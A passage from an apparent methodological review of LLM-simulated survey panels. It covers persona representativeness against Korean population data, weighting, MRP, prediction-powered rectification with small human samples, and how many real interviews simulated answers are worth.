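The personas' ages stay fixed while South Korea's population gets older. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the share of registered adults aged 70 and over rose from 15.2% to 16.3%. The register's distribution shifted by 1.60 points over those 15 months, more than twice the smallest distance between the register and the personas. Across the 19 months that Song and Hong tested, the distance between the two ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 points. Raking to each month's totals narrowed the range to 0.67–0.94 points.

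The definition of the population matters about as much. The register counts Korean nationals at their registered address, even if they live abroad, and leaves out foreigners. The census counts people where they usually live, and its full total includes 1.9 million foreign adults. The personas were 0.56 points from the 2024 census count of nationals but 1.42 points from the full total. The 0.56-point gap is within the range that a random draw of a million people would produce. The personas were 1.39 points from the next year's census count of nationals.

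The right reference is the population that the researcher wants to describe, even if another reference gives a smaller figure. Korean pollsters use the resident register for elections, while a study of everyone living in the country needs a count that includes foreign residents. A sample that matches Korean nationals well may still match that wider population poorly. NVIDIA's documentation names the national statistics service as a source, but not the tables, their dates or whom they cover. Song and Hong want providers to disclose these details and users to repeat the check against current figures.

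Weighting works well as an audit here because the personas' traits are on record and the government publishes the cell counts, so the audit doesn't require querying a model. The weights also show which cells have too many or too few personas. For example, a cell with a weight of 1.24 has about a fifth fewer than it should.

The audit checks who is in the sample, not how they answer. Song and Hong call demographic alignment "necessary but not sufficient" for valid responses, and compare it to a quota sample, which can match the population on sex and age and still be unrepresentative. They also cite a simulation of Korean election polls by Jang, Hong and Cho (2014), in which controlling for region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. Weighting helped only to the extent that the traits used for weighting explained the vote.

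### Traits that the weights leave out

The same million personas look less representative on other traits. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, confirmed the close match on age, sex and province, but found that the share of people with bachelor's degrees was 7.1 points too high, the share with graduate degrees 2.4 points too high, and the share who were unmarried 9.3 points too low. Weighting by age, sex and province doesn't target these errors. The surplus of degree holders is particularly unhelpful because people with more schooling already write more of the text that models learn from.

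The personas' combinations of traits are less accurate than the totals for each trait. According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, education, income and field of study influence a persona's occupation independently, whereas in real life they interact. Bae found that women's share of male-dominated occupations was two to three times higher among the personas than in official figures. The share of graduates working as plant and machine operators differs by about 15 percentage points between engineering and humanities graduates in real life, but by only 1 point among the personas. Military service is about equally common among personas of all ages, although South Korea conscripts young men.

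Adding education to the raking targets would correct the number of graduates, but adding occupation as a separate total would leave most of the excess of women in male-dominated jobs. Poststratifying on sex and occupation together would correct that excess, but it requires matching the personas' jobs to the official classes. The personas have 2,120 different job titles, and Bae had to write rules to sort them. The rules covered 96.1% of the personas.

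Official tables can't correct problems in the written descriptions. Bae cites Li and colleagues (2025), among others, for evidence that persona-generating systems amplify some social biases and flatten differences between people. Suppose the model that writes the descriptions makes nearly every young person in Seoul enthusiastic about new technology. Weights can change how much young people in Seoul count, but they can't add the missing ones who dislike new technology.

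Personas can also be selected on more than demographics. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) describes a method that extracts personas from real social media content, then selects among them in two steps to match a target population. The first step uses importance sampling, which favours personas that are rarer among the candidates than in the target population, using the same ratio as a poststratification weight. The second uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

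The resulting personas outperformed widely used persona sets on seven tasks. This is encouraging, though beating other persona sets is a lower standard than matching a good survey. The method also leaves out people who never post on social media, because its candidate personas come from social media posts.

### What happens to the answers

In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had two models answer questions from the Korea Media Panel Survey as personas from the NVIDIA set. The models were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, and each received about 8,000 personas. The questions covered attitudes to technology and digital services such as messaging apps, streaming and generative AI. Kim and Cho then poststratified the answers by sex and age and compared them with the survey's weighted estimates.

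The average error was between 14 and 19 percentage points, depending on the model and the survey year. Even before weighting, differences between the full persona set and the register in sex, age and province could account for less than two points of this error. The rest had to come from other sources, mainly the models' answers.

The two models also made different mistakes, with Gemini's errors fitting an age stereotype and EXAONE's fitting a general tendency to agree. Excluding teenagers, whom the persona set barely covers, the gap between the errors for the most overestimated and most underestimated groups was 39.5 points with Gemini and 31.2 with EXAONE. The models roughly reproduced which services were more popular, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.91 between simulated and real usage rates across services.

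Answers, like population counts, change over time. The models overestimated the use of generative AI, and Kim and Cho suggest that Gemini's answers, at least, reflected a later period than the survey. Updating the population weights would not correct this mismatch, because the habits of people in the same cell had changed.

Errors on a filter question can also change the mix of people who answer the next one, even if the full sample matches the census. The Korean survey asks about YouTube and short videos only if a person uses video streaming. Every cell in the 2024 simulation had at least 478 Gemini personas, but in one cell only 25 reported using streaming. EXAONE's smallest group of streamers was 402. To deal with this, Kim and Cho used separate population shares for the YouTube and short-video questions.

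Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, compares estimates before and after raking. The simulated panels had up to 500 personas each and answered questions that let people select several options, on topics such as media use and recent life events. The questions came from six sets used in the United States, Britain and Germany. Some of the panels' demographic totals were off by as much as 5.4 points. Raking corrected these totals, but the average error of the estimates rose from 17.56 to 17.71 points. When the models gave a probability for each option instead of selecting options, the average error fell from 10.64 to 10.60 points after raking.

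These panels also contained much less information than their size suggests. Each persona had only four traits, so 500 respondents came from 57 to 120 distinct prompts. A model gives nearly the same answers to the same prompt, so Doudkin treated each distinct prompt as one unit. This typically made the uncertainty intervals 2.27 times as wide as when every respondent was treated as separate.

Reweighting cannot recover an answer that no simulated respondent gave, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. In the three sets of questions where the simulated and real populations matched best, this was true of 66 of the 128 combinations of a model and an answer option. Two of the five models produced no Americans who had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of the real respondents had.

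Asking for probabilities removed all 66 gaps and reduced the error by 4.5 to 7.3 points on the American questions in this comparison. On a German question that allowed at most two choices, two models gave probabilities that added up to more than six choices per person. Scaling the probabilities down to the limit made them more accurate than the selected answers. For these panels, changing how the models answered helped far more than reweighting the personas.

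### Passing simulated answers through MRP

Unlike ordinary weighting, MRP re-estimates the cell averages before combining them. To test whether this helps, Gordon, Petrova and colleagues (2026) surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer topics, then simulated the same people with increasingly detailed personas. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) reports that the team put the simulated answers to 21 questions through the same MRP steps as the human ones, and that this left the remaining error unchanged. Gordon, quoted in Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, similarly wrote that MRP "couldn't touch what remained".

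The way partial pooling works may explain why. In the simplest version, a constant k sets how far a small cell's average moves toward the prediction from its traits, and k equals the variance within cells divided by the variance between them. The variances that Suchecki and Florès estimated for their profiles would give a k of about 4.3 for people and 0.4 for Gemini. With five respondents in a cell, the cell's own average would get 54% of the weight for people but 92% for Gemini. The simulated members of a cell agree so closely that MRP would treat even a badly exaggerated average as well measured. More pooling would move the average toward predictions from other simulated answers, which can share the same errors.

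As in Doudkin's tests, changing the form of the answer was more effective. Gordon and colleagues reduced the error by 35% to 48% by asking each persona for a set of probabilities instead of a single choice. Adding interview transcripts halved the loss of variety, but no method was as accurate as a second human sample. The researchers work for Prolific, an online survey platform, so they have a commercial interest in human respondents. Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated panels, which makes the agreement between the two studies more persuasive.

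### Matching totals without simulating anyone

Both studies also asked the models directly for the population percentages, without personas. Gordon reports that simulating 996 individuals from their demographic traits produced roughly three times the error of this simpler request. Doudkin compared the methods in nine pairings of a model with a set of questions. The direct request beat the panels of individual choices in all nine, with an average error of 6.27 points against 12.39. Probabilities from each persona, scaled where necessary, had a lower average error than the direct request, at 5.34 points.

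A model can produce totals similar to a published survey's without simulating any respondents. This weakens the common argument that simulated panels must represent real people because their totals match a survey's.

Correctly naming the most popular option is even weaker evidence. Suppose real support for three options is 45%, 35% and 20%. A simulation in which everyone chooses the leading option gets the winner right but overstates its support by 55 points. Gordon reports that the method worst at reproducing the distribution was among the best at picking winners.

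Published totals also make it easy to overlook how little the personas contribute to estimates for particular groups. Doudkin used the records of an American survey to calculate unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups. Using the national percentages for every group, without any simulation, gave an average error of 7.00 points, slightly lower than the 7.47 for the direct request and the 7.65 for the better of the two panel methods.

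## Experiments that correct simulated answers with a small human sample

Reweighting the personas doesn't correct the model's errors, and a researcher can find those errors only by asking real people the same question. A small group may be enough. The researcher asks, say, 100 people, has the model predict each person's answer, and compares the predictions with the real answers. If the predictions are 7 points too high for these 100 people, they are probably about 7 points too high for everyone else, so the researcher subtracts 7. This correction is called rectification, and the 100 people are the calibration sample.

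Computer scientists usually call the method prediction-powered inference, the name Angelopoulos and colleagues gave it in 2023. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) equates it with a much older survey statistics tool that uses exact figures for a sample to correct a rough figure for the whole population.

### How the correction works

The researcher needs two sets of people. One is a large file, such as census records, that lists people's traits but not their opinions. The other is the calibration sample, which has both traits and real answers. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both sets, and then

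corrected estimate = average of f over the N people in the file + average of (y − f) over the n people in the calibration sample

Here f is the model's prediction for a person and y is that person's real answer.

Suppose the predictions for 10,000 people in the file average 54% in favour of a policy. For the 100 people in the calibration sample, the predictions average 55%, but 48% of them are in favour. The average gap is −7 points, so the corrected estimate is 54 − 7 = 47%.

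The corrected estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, provided both sets are random samples from the same population. Wei and Zhu (2026) explain why in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. The average prediction has the expected value E(f), and the average gap between human answers and predictions has the expected value E(y) − E(f). Adding the two cancels E(f) and leaves E(y), the true figure. If a model predicted "yes" for everyone, the average prediction for the file would be 100% and the gap would be −52 points, so the corrected estimate would be 48%, the same as the human result alone.

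The variance of the estimate also has two parts:

variance ≈ Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

The first part is tiny because the file is large. The second depends on how much the gap varies from person to person. In the example, the model might wrongly predict "yes" for 14 of the 100 people and wrongly predict "no" for 7. The gap then has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the standard error is 0.45 / √100, or 4.5 points, compared with 5.0 points for the 100 human answers alone.

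Rectification therefore improves the simulated estimate much more than the human one. It removes a bias of about 7 points from the simulated estimate. The sample of 100 people was already unbiased, and adding 10,000 predictions reduces the standard error of its estimate by only half a point.

### When the predictions add noise

Even that half point depends on an unusually good model. The one in the example correctly predicts the answers of 79 people in 100, a correlation of 0.59 between predicted and real answers. In Suchecki and Florès's European data, Gemini's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with individuals' answers. If the model in the example did no better than that, the gap between predicted and real answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.60 and the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 6.0 points, so the researcher would do better to use the human sample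 alone.

A refinement called power tuning avoids this by controlling how far the estimate relies on the model:

corrected estimate = average of y + λ × (average of f in the file − average of f in the calibration sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and λ = 0 gives the plain human average. The best λ is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, which is the slope of a regression of real answers on predicted ones. The researcher estimates it from the calibration sample. With this λ, the variance of the estimate is about Var(y) × (1 − ρ²) / n, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real answers. In the example, the standard error falls to 4.0 points with a correlation of 0.59 and to 4.8 with a correlation of 0.28. If the model's predictions are worthless, λ is near zero and using them adds almost no error.

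### A diet survey and two Pew questions

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions on three questions that Americans had already answered. One came from a national health survey in which 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the target was their average energy intake, 1,766 kilocalories a day. The other two, from Pew's panel, were whether people live better than their parents did at the same age and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major cases. Each Pew question had between 600 and 700 respondents.

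For each question, the researchers used 100 people's answers as the calibration sample and predicted everyone else's with GPT-4o mini and three small open models. They made these predictions in four ways, two of which used fine-tuning (further training on survey answers). This table gives the average error over the three questions, as a percentage of the true value.

| How the model predicted | No correction | Full correction (λ = 1) | Tuned correction |
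|---|---|---|---|
| From demographic traits | 55.6% | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| From a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| After fine-tuning on earlier waves of the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| After fine-tuning on other Pew questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |

Krsteski and colleagues conclude that about 100 human answers reduce the bias to below 5%. On average, this holds for three of the four methods. The full correction is unbiased in theory but did worse. These error figures include random error as well as bias, and the full correction added so much noise that its effective sample size was 32% to 43% smaller than that of the 100 people alone.

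Most of the accuracy of the tuned results in the last column came from the 100 people rather than the simulation, because the values of λ were small. They averaged 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. With a λ of 0.05, the estimate is the human average plus a twentieth of the model's adjustment. The model increased the effective size of the human sample by between 1% and 7% on average, depending on the method.

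### Errors that differ between groups

Rectification corrects the average error, so estimates for individual groups can still be wrong. In the earlier hypothetical poll, the model overstated support by 10 points among people without a degree and by 2 points among graduates, for an average error of 7.2 points. Subtracting 7.2 points from both groups' estimates corrects the national figure and reduces the error for non-graduates to 2.8 points. But the estimate for graduates goes from 2 points too high to 5.2 points too low.

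Krsteski and colleagues found a real case of this in the diet survey. After they applied one overall correction to a fine-tuned model, the error fell in six of the seven groups they checked, including from 13.9% to 8.7% for men, but it rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

Correcting each group separately avoids this problem but requires enough real people in every group. If 35 of the 100 people in the calibration sample are graduates and the gap varies as much as before, the standard error for graduates alone is 7.6 points. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, correct each group's estimate and then apply the partial pooling used in MRP. This made the estimates more accurate in two tests, but both tests were about how well AI systems perform on different kinds of task, not public opinion.

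The correction also changes only the estimate, not the simulated answers, so a researcher who asks the same personas a follow-up question starts again with a biased sample. It does not help predict individuals' answers either. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić's slides on the diet study show a profile of white women aged 66 to 70 who weigh 60 to 70 kilograms and follow no special diet. Their actual intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories, and the models could not tell these women apart.

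### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning uses human answers to change the model instead of its output. The researcher trains the model further on many examples, each containing a question, a person's traits and that person's answer. This adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the answers better. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 project by Kolluri and colleagues that used 2.9 million answers from more than 400,000 participants in social science experiments and reduced prediction error on new experiments by 26% to 30% compared with GPT-4o.

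A model fine-tuned on one kind of question may not do well on another. In the diet survey, the model that Krsteski and colleagues fine-tuned on the first wave had an error of only 7.0% on the second, before any correction. But the two waves asked the same thing, and reusing people's answers from the earlier day gave an error of 7.6%. On the two Pew questions, which were new to the model, the same approach had errors of 34% and 63%. The model fine-tuned on thousands of other Pew questions had an error of 181% on average energy intake. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) also stresses that fine-tuning relies on good human answers for the specific task.

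Choi and colleagues tried to use the answers of a pilot sample of 74 people to reproduce those of 1,392 others. All 1,466 had taken part in a South Korean survey in May 2020, in which they rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false, on a four-point scale. The researchers gave the language model detailed profiles that covered attitudes, news habits and demographic traits.

They scored each method on discernment, a person's average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The first score in the table measures how well the simulation reproduced the links between discernment and 12 traits, with 1 as a perfect match. The second is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of discernment, so lower is better. The third is the correlation with individual people's discernment.

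| Method | Links with traits | Distance between distributions | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt with one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All claims at once, with five pilot respondents' answers as examples | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned, answering in text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, choosing between fixed options | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

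The best fine-tuned model scored best on all three measures, but its lead over prompting with one claim at a time is clear only for the distribution, because the uncertainty ranges for the other two measures overlap. The two fine-tuned models differed only in how they gave their answers, yet one did much worse than a prompt that used no human answers. Choi and colleagues drew one pilot sample and trained each model once, so another draw might change the ranking.

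Rectification produces an average rating for each claim instead of simulated individuals, so Choi and colleagues evaluated only the averages. Real people gave the false claims an average rating of 2.04 and the true ones 3.13. The simplest prompt gave 1.77 and 3.45, and the correction brought these much closer to the human ratings, at 2.12 and 3.08. Another prompt already almost matched the human ratings, at 2.02 and 3.13, and the correction moved it further away, to 2.11 and 3.07. After correction, all four prompts were within 0.02 of one another. This is likely because the corrected figures mostly reproduced the averages of the 74 people, including whatever was unusual about that group.

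A researcher cannot use the same people's answers for both fine-tuning and rectification. A model that has memorised the pilot sample's answers predicts them almost perfectly, so the measured gap between predicted and real answers is close to zero and the correction has almost no effect. One fine-tuned model rated the false claims at 1.57. Rectification with the pilot answers it had trained on changed this to 1.58, although the true figure was 2.04.

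When fine-tuning and rectification use answers from different people, the researcher has to decide how many people to assign to each. Krsteski and colleagues tried several splits of 1,000 answers to the diet question. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for rectification. Using more for fine-tuning made the estimates less variable on average but increased the bias.

Fine-tuning may also work better for some groups than others. The best model in the Korean study scored 0.85 overall for links with traits, but only 0.40 among conservatives and 0.69 in the oldest age group. Choi and colleagues call these gaps suggestive because the groups are small.

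### Which questions most need human answers

A survey usually has many questions, and a model may predict the answers to some of them much better than others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, work out how to divide a fixed number of human answers among the questions. They define a question's rectification difficulty, A, as the variance that remains after the tuned correction:

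A = Var(y − λf)

With n human answers to a question, the corrected estimate has a variance of A / n, where A is the question's difficulty. If all questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, the combined variance is smallest when each question's share of the answers is proportional to √A. For example, a question with a difficulty of 0.24 is four times as difficult as one with a difficulty of 0.06, so it should get twice as many answers. With 300 answers in total, a split of 200 and 100 gives a combined variance of 0.0018, compared with 0.0020 for an equal split.

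Difficulty is different from inaccuracy. A model that overstates everyone's answer by exactly 20 points is very inaccurate, but a single human answer is enough to correct it. A model that gives every persona the true national average gets the overall average right, but its answers contain no information about how people differ, so they cannot make the human sample more precise. Lack of variety in simulated answers is therefore as damaging to rectification as it is to other uses.

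Ye and Yoganarasimhan measured difficulty on 68 Twin-2K-500 questions answered by GPT-4o and 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The full correction did not reduce the variance for 58 of the 68 Twin-2K-500 questions. The best λ was zero for 26 of the 68 and 40 of the 133, so the model's answers added nothing to the human answers on those questions.

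Many of those 40 were contested political questions, including seven of the nine items on Gaza, five of the eight on Ukraine, and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election. Gemini gave nearly the same answer to such questions for every persona, possibly because its developers had trained it to avoid taking political sides. Pollsters would usually much rather have help with vote choice than with voter registration, but Gemini was far more useful on registration, where it was right 95% of the time and the best λ was 0.49.

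A new question's difficulty is unknown until people have answered it, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a predictor on the wording and answer options of earlier questions and used its predictions to divide the human answers among questions. Compared with an equal split and no model, this reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% on Twin-2K-500 and 10.5% on the election study. The tuned correction alone, with an equal split, accounted for only 3.6 and 1.5 percentage points of these reductions, respectively.

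Most of the gain thus came from deciding where to ask people, and simulated answers played a small part in that decision. On Twin-2K-500 the model reduced the variance by only 4.1% on average, so a question's difficulty depended mainly on how much people disagreed. Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that their method also beats a classical rule based on human disagreement alone. Small trial surveys were a poor substitute for the predictor. Using a third of the 2,000 available answers to try out every question gave such noisy estimates of difficulty that the error rose by 4.6%.

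### Learning a correction from other questions

Rectification requires human answers to the question the researcher is studying. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, instead learned a correction from other questions that people had already answered. They trained a predictor to estimate the average human answer from a question's wording and the answers GPT-4o gave as 50 different personas. The predictor used all 50 answers, not just their average, because the spread may also be informative. For example, an average of 3 on a five-point scale could come from general indifference or from a split between 1 and 5.

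They trained the predictor on 80% of the questions in each of three datasets and tested it on the rest. The third dataset contained maths questions for middle-school students. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the answer scale's full range.

| Dataset | GPT-4o's average, uncorrected | Predictor with the question's wording only | With the average of GPT-4o's answers | With all 50 answers |
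|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 6.7 |
| OpinionQA | 15.5 | 11.7 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Maths questions | 20.6 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 8.5 |

The simulated answers clearly improved predictions, and using all 50 helped more than using only their average. But a predictor given no simulated answers was still more accurate than the uncorrected simulation on all three datasets. The simulated answers helped even less in predicting individual people's answers. On OpinionQA, the uncorrected simulation's error was 22.3% of the scale. The predictor's error was 17.1% with only the question and the person's traits, and 15.7% with simulated answers too.

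The results may be too optimistic for new surveys. Jiang and Liu divided the questions at random, so the training questions could include near-copies of a test question. When Ye and Yoganarasimhan used Twin-2K-500, they kept whole families of similar questions apart to avoid overstating how well a predictor works on new questions. The Twin-2K-500 test also had only about 21 questions. For the maths questions, the predictor estimated the average option number students chose, from 1 to 4, which does not show how many answered correctly.

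Unlike rectification, a learned correction is not guaranteed to be unbiased. It works only to the extent that the model makes the same kinds of error on the new question as on the old ones, and checking this requires human answers to the new question.

### People missing from the calibration sample

The guarantee for rectification requires the calibration sample to represent the target population. Suppose that a quarter of the population is offline and the 100 people in the calibration sample come from an online panel. The model predicts 54% support for both groups, while true support is 47% among people online and 31% among people offline. The model's prediction is about 7 points too high for the panel, so the corrected estimate is 47%, but true support in the whole population is 43%.

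Kawano, Li and Parker show the problem with a dataset in which people rated chatbots' replies. They drew samples that were about twice as likely to include replies the users had rejected, which produced a bias similar to that of a typical survey of online volunteers. Larger samples did not reduce the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. Rectification would not have helped, because the gaps between predictions and ratings are also biased in a biased sample.

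Wei and Zhu use survey weights to make both the large file and the calibration sample represent the same target population, then calculate the correction from the weighted gaps. A researcher could likewise poststratify or rake the 100 people. Within each cell, people who answered could then hold different opinions from people who did not, as long as the model's average error was the same for both groups.

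This is a weaker requirement if the model predicts the differences between the two groups reasonably well. In the example, the online panel would have been enough if the model had predicted 38% for people offline, because the model's error would then have been 7 points for everyone. But models tend to be less accurate for poorer and less educated people, who are also more likely to be offline.

Weighting also requires the calibration sample to include people from each group. If offline people make up a quarter of the population and the sample includes only five of them, the correction for that quarter depends on five answers. If the sample includes none, the correction comes entirely from other people. Groups that write little on the web and rarely answer surveys are underrepresented both in the text that shaped the predictions and in the sample meant to correct them.

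### Borrowing a correction from other countries

A researcher who has no calibration sample for a country might borrow a correction from other countries. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested this on 60 questions from GlobalOpinionQA in 12 countries, including Kenya, Pakistan, Mexico, Japan and the United States. Six language models answered each question as randomly chosen people from each country. For every answer option, Zerhoudi measured the models' average error in seven of the countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five.

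The average error in those five countries fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. To check that this was not due to chance, Zerhoudi also applied corrections from unrelated questions, and the error rose to 24.6 points. So part of a model's error on a question carries over from one country to another. The remaining error would still be enough to make many minorities look like majorities.

Zerhoudi also estimated how much of the error was shared across models and countries. About 58% of the error variance was common to all six models, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country. Multiplying the two suggests that a borrowed correction could remove a little under 40% of the error variance. Another 21% was common to the models but differed between countries. Adding more models would not reveal that part, because they all make the same mistake. Finding it requires answers from people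 in that country.

The benefit varied widely between questions. Zerhoudi sorted the questions by how much of their error was constant across the seven countries. In the other five countries, the correction removed 12.3 points of error for the third of questions with the most constant errors and 1.9 points for the third with the least constant errors. A researcher can make this check before using a borrowed correction, because it requires answers only from the countries that already have surveys.

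A borrowed correction uses the model only to predict how the new country differs from the original seven. Suppose that 40% of people in the seven countries agree with a statement, while the model predicts 60% for those countries and 65% for the new one. The correction is −20 points, so the estimate for the new country is 45%, which is the human average from the seven countries plus the 5-point difference that the model predicts. The researcher could also have used the 40% as the estimate, without any simulation. The comparison with unrelated corrections does not show whether adding the model's 5 points makes the estimate better or worse.

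Zerhoudi chose the 12 countries from those with the most survey data, so the experiment does not cover places where pollsters rarely work. Krsteski and colleagues used only American surveys, with prompts in English, and warn against drawing global conclusions from them. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), which studies a Mandarin-speaking democracy, notes that existing evaluations overwhelmingly use English-language surveys of rich Western democracies. Borrowed corrections would be most useful in countries with few surveys, but those countries also have the fewest real answers to test them against.

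## How many interviews a language model can save

A researcher who can afford 100 interviews needs to know whether simulated answers would help as much as 10 more interviews or 1,000 more. An error figure in percentage points does not answer this, because it leaves out how accurate the 100 interviews would be on their own. Several researchers have therefore measured how many real respondents simulated answers are worth, and most of their figures are in the tens.

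In the Korean study of media use, Kim and Cho corrected their simulated panel with real answers from 30% of the survey's respondents. The average error for groups defined by sex and age fell from 18.3 points to 4.9 with Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 with EXAONE. But averaging the same real answers in each group, with no simulation, gave an error of 3.6 points. The corrected panel was more accurate only when there were few real answers, and a simple statistical model matched it at somewhere between 250 and 860 answers.

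### Ten methods on the same survey

That study did not include MRP, the method a pollster would normally use for small groups. Kim added it in November 2026 in a larger comparison of ten methods on the same survey and simulated answers. Kim registered the methods, the measures and the rule for declaring a winner beforehand. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis looks best, although Kim already knew the data and had run a pilot with 100 respondents.

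Each method estimated what share of people in each of 14 cells (two sexes by seven age bands) use a service, such as video streaming or a messaging app. The full survey of 8,675 people supplied the true figures. Kim drew samples of 50 to 800 people from it, 200 times for each size, and tested every method on the same samples. The table shows the average error per cell, in percentage points, for the six services in the main analysis. Direct estimation means averaging the real answers in each cell.

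| Method | 50 people | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average for all cells | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| Direct estimation | 13.0 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| MRP | 8.8 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Simulated panel (EXAONE), corrected with the real answers | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

With 100 respondents, MRP was as accurate as direct estimation with about 384. Kim calculated the 384 figure from a curve fitted to the errors of the direct estimates, error = 57.7 × n^−0.367. MRP with about seven respondents per cell therefore matched direct estimation with about 27, because MRP also used the answers of people of the same sex or age. Kim had predicted that direct estimation would become as accurate as MRP at between 200 and 400 respondents, but it was still less accurate at 800.

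With 50 respondents, the corrected panel matched MRP, but it hardly improved as more were added. Its correction assumes that the model's error changes linearly with age, so more interviews cannot remove error that varies with age in any other way. With 800 respondents, the panel did worse than direct estimation, which would have needed only about 350 people to match it.

When there were few new respondents, the previous wave of the survey was the most accurate source. Its unchanged figures had an error of 3.7 points with no new interviews, partly because that wave had 9,699 respondents. When Kim drew equally small samples from it, they were less accurate than MRP at every size. Last year's survey is still worth using for a researcher who already has it, because those interviews cost nothing more.

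### Groups with no respondents at all

Simulated answers are more likely to help with a group that nobody interviewed. Kim tested this by removing one cell at a time from the real samples and estimating it from the other 13. The result depended on how the simulated data were used in the estimate.

One way is to use the simulated rate as a prior, a starting estimate that real answers then revise:

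estimate for cell j = (yⱼ + κ × p₀ⱼ) / (nⱼ + κ)

Here nⱼ is the number of real respondents in the cell, yⱼ is how many of them use the service, p₀ⱼ is the simulated rate, and κ is the number of respondents that the simulated rate counts as. Suppose the simulated rate is 60% and κ is 20. If the sample contains five people from the cell and one of them uses the service, the estimate is (1 + 12) / 25 = 52%. If it contains nobody from the cell, the estimate is 12 / 20 = 60%, which is just the simulated rate, no matter how many people are interviewed in other cells.

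In the comparison, with EXAONE's rates as the prior, the error for withheld cells was 14.4 points at every sample size, worse than giving the missing cell the average of everyone else. When Kim used the previous wave as the prior, the error also stayed the same at every sample size, though that wave was a much better starting point. The problem is setting a separate prior for each cell. MRP also uses priors, but they link the cells, so answers from one cell inform the others.

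Another way is to treat the simulated rates as biased measurements. Kim compared them with the real rates in the 13 observed cells, fitted a straight line to the differences by age, and subtracted the line's value for the missing cell. This reduced the error with 50 respondents to 9.5 points. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the bias, so the correction also adds noise. When Kim corrected the previous wave in the same way with 100 respondents, its error rose from 3.7 points to 5.6, because there was little bias to remove. With 800 respondents, the correction reduced the error slightly, to 3.3 points.

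The third way is to put the simulated rates into MRP as a covariate, an extra trait of each cell alongside sex and age:

log-odds of use in cell j = baseline + sex effect + age effect + γ × (sⱼ − average s)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the share who use the service to the share who don't, and sⱼ is the log-odds of the simulated rate. The multilevel model estimates γ from the cells that have real answers. If the simulated rates exaggerate differences between cells, a small γ can shrink those differences. If the simulated rates contain no useful information, γ should be close to zero, which leaves ordinary MRP. The table compares the errors for withheld cells.

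| Method | 50 people | 100 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone else | 13.7 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| Fixed prior (EXAONE) | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Bias correction (EXAONE) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| MRP with more detailed age and sex effects | 9.9 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| MRP with EXAONE's rates as a covariate | 10.3 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| MRP with Gemini's rates as a covariate | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

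The covariate results are exploratory because Kim devised this version after the registered comparison, and it needs a test on new data. The benefit also depended on the language model. A more detailed MRP, which shares information between neighbouring age bands and uses no simulated data, did slightly better than ordinary MRP with EXAONE's rates. Only Gemini's rates gave an improvement beyond what the more detailed MRP achieved.

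However, Gemini did worse than EXAONE after the straight-line correction, with an error of 10.1 points against 9.5. Kim's explanation is that the covariate uses only the pattern of differences between cells, so a wrong overall level does no harm. The model with the smallest error before correction therefore isn't necessarily the best one for this purpose.

Kim's registered prediction was that simulated data would beat the statistical methods on withheld cells. The statistical methods did better in 22 of 40 comparisons, and eight were too close to call. Simulation did better in the other ten, all against a simpler method that ignores age and sex. The test was also easier than many real cases because Kim withheld only one cell at a time. When women in their twenties were missing, for example, the sample could still include men in their twenties.

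### Missing teenagers and narrow intervals

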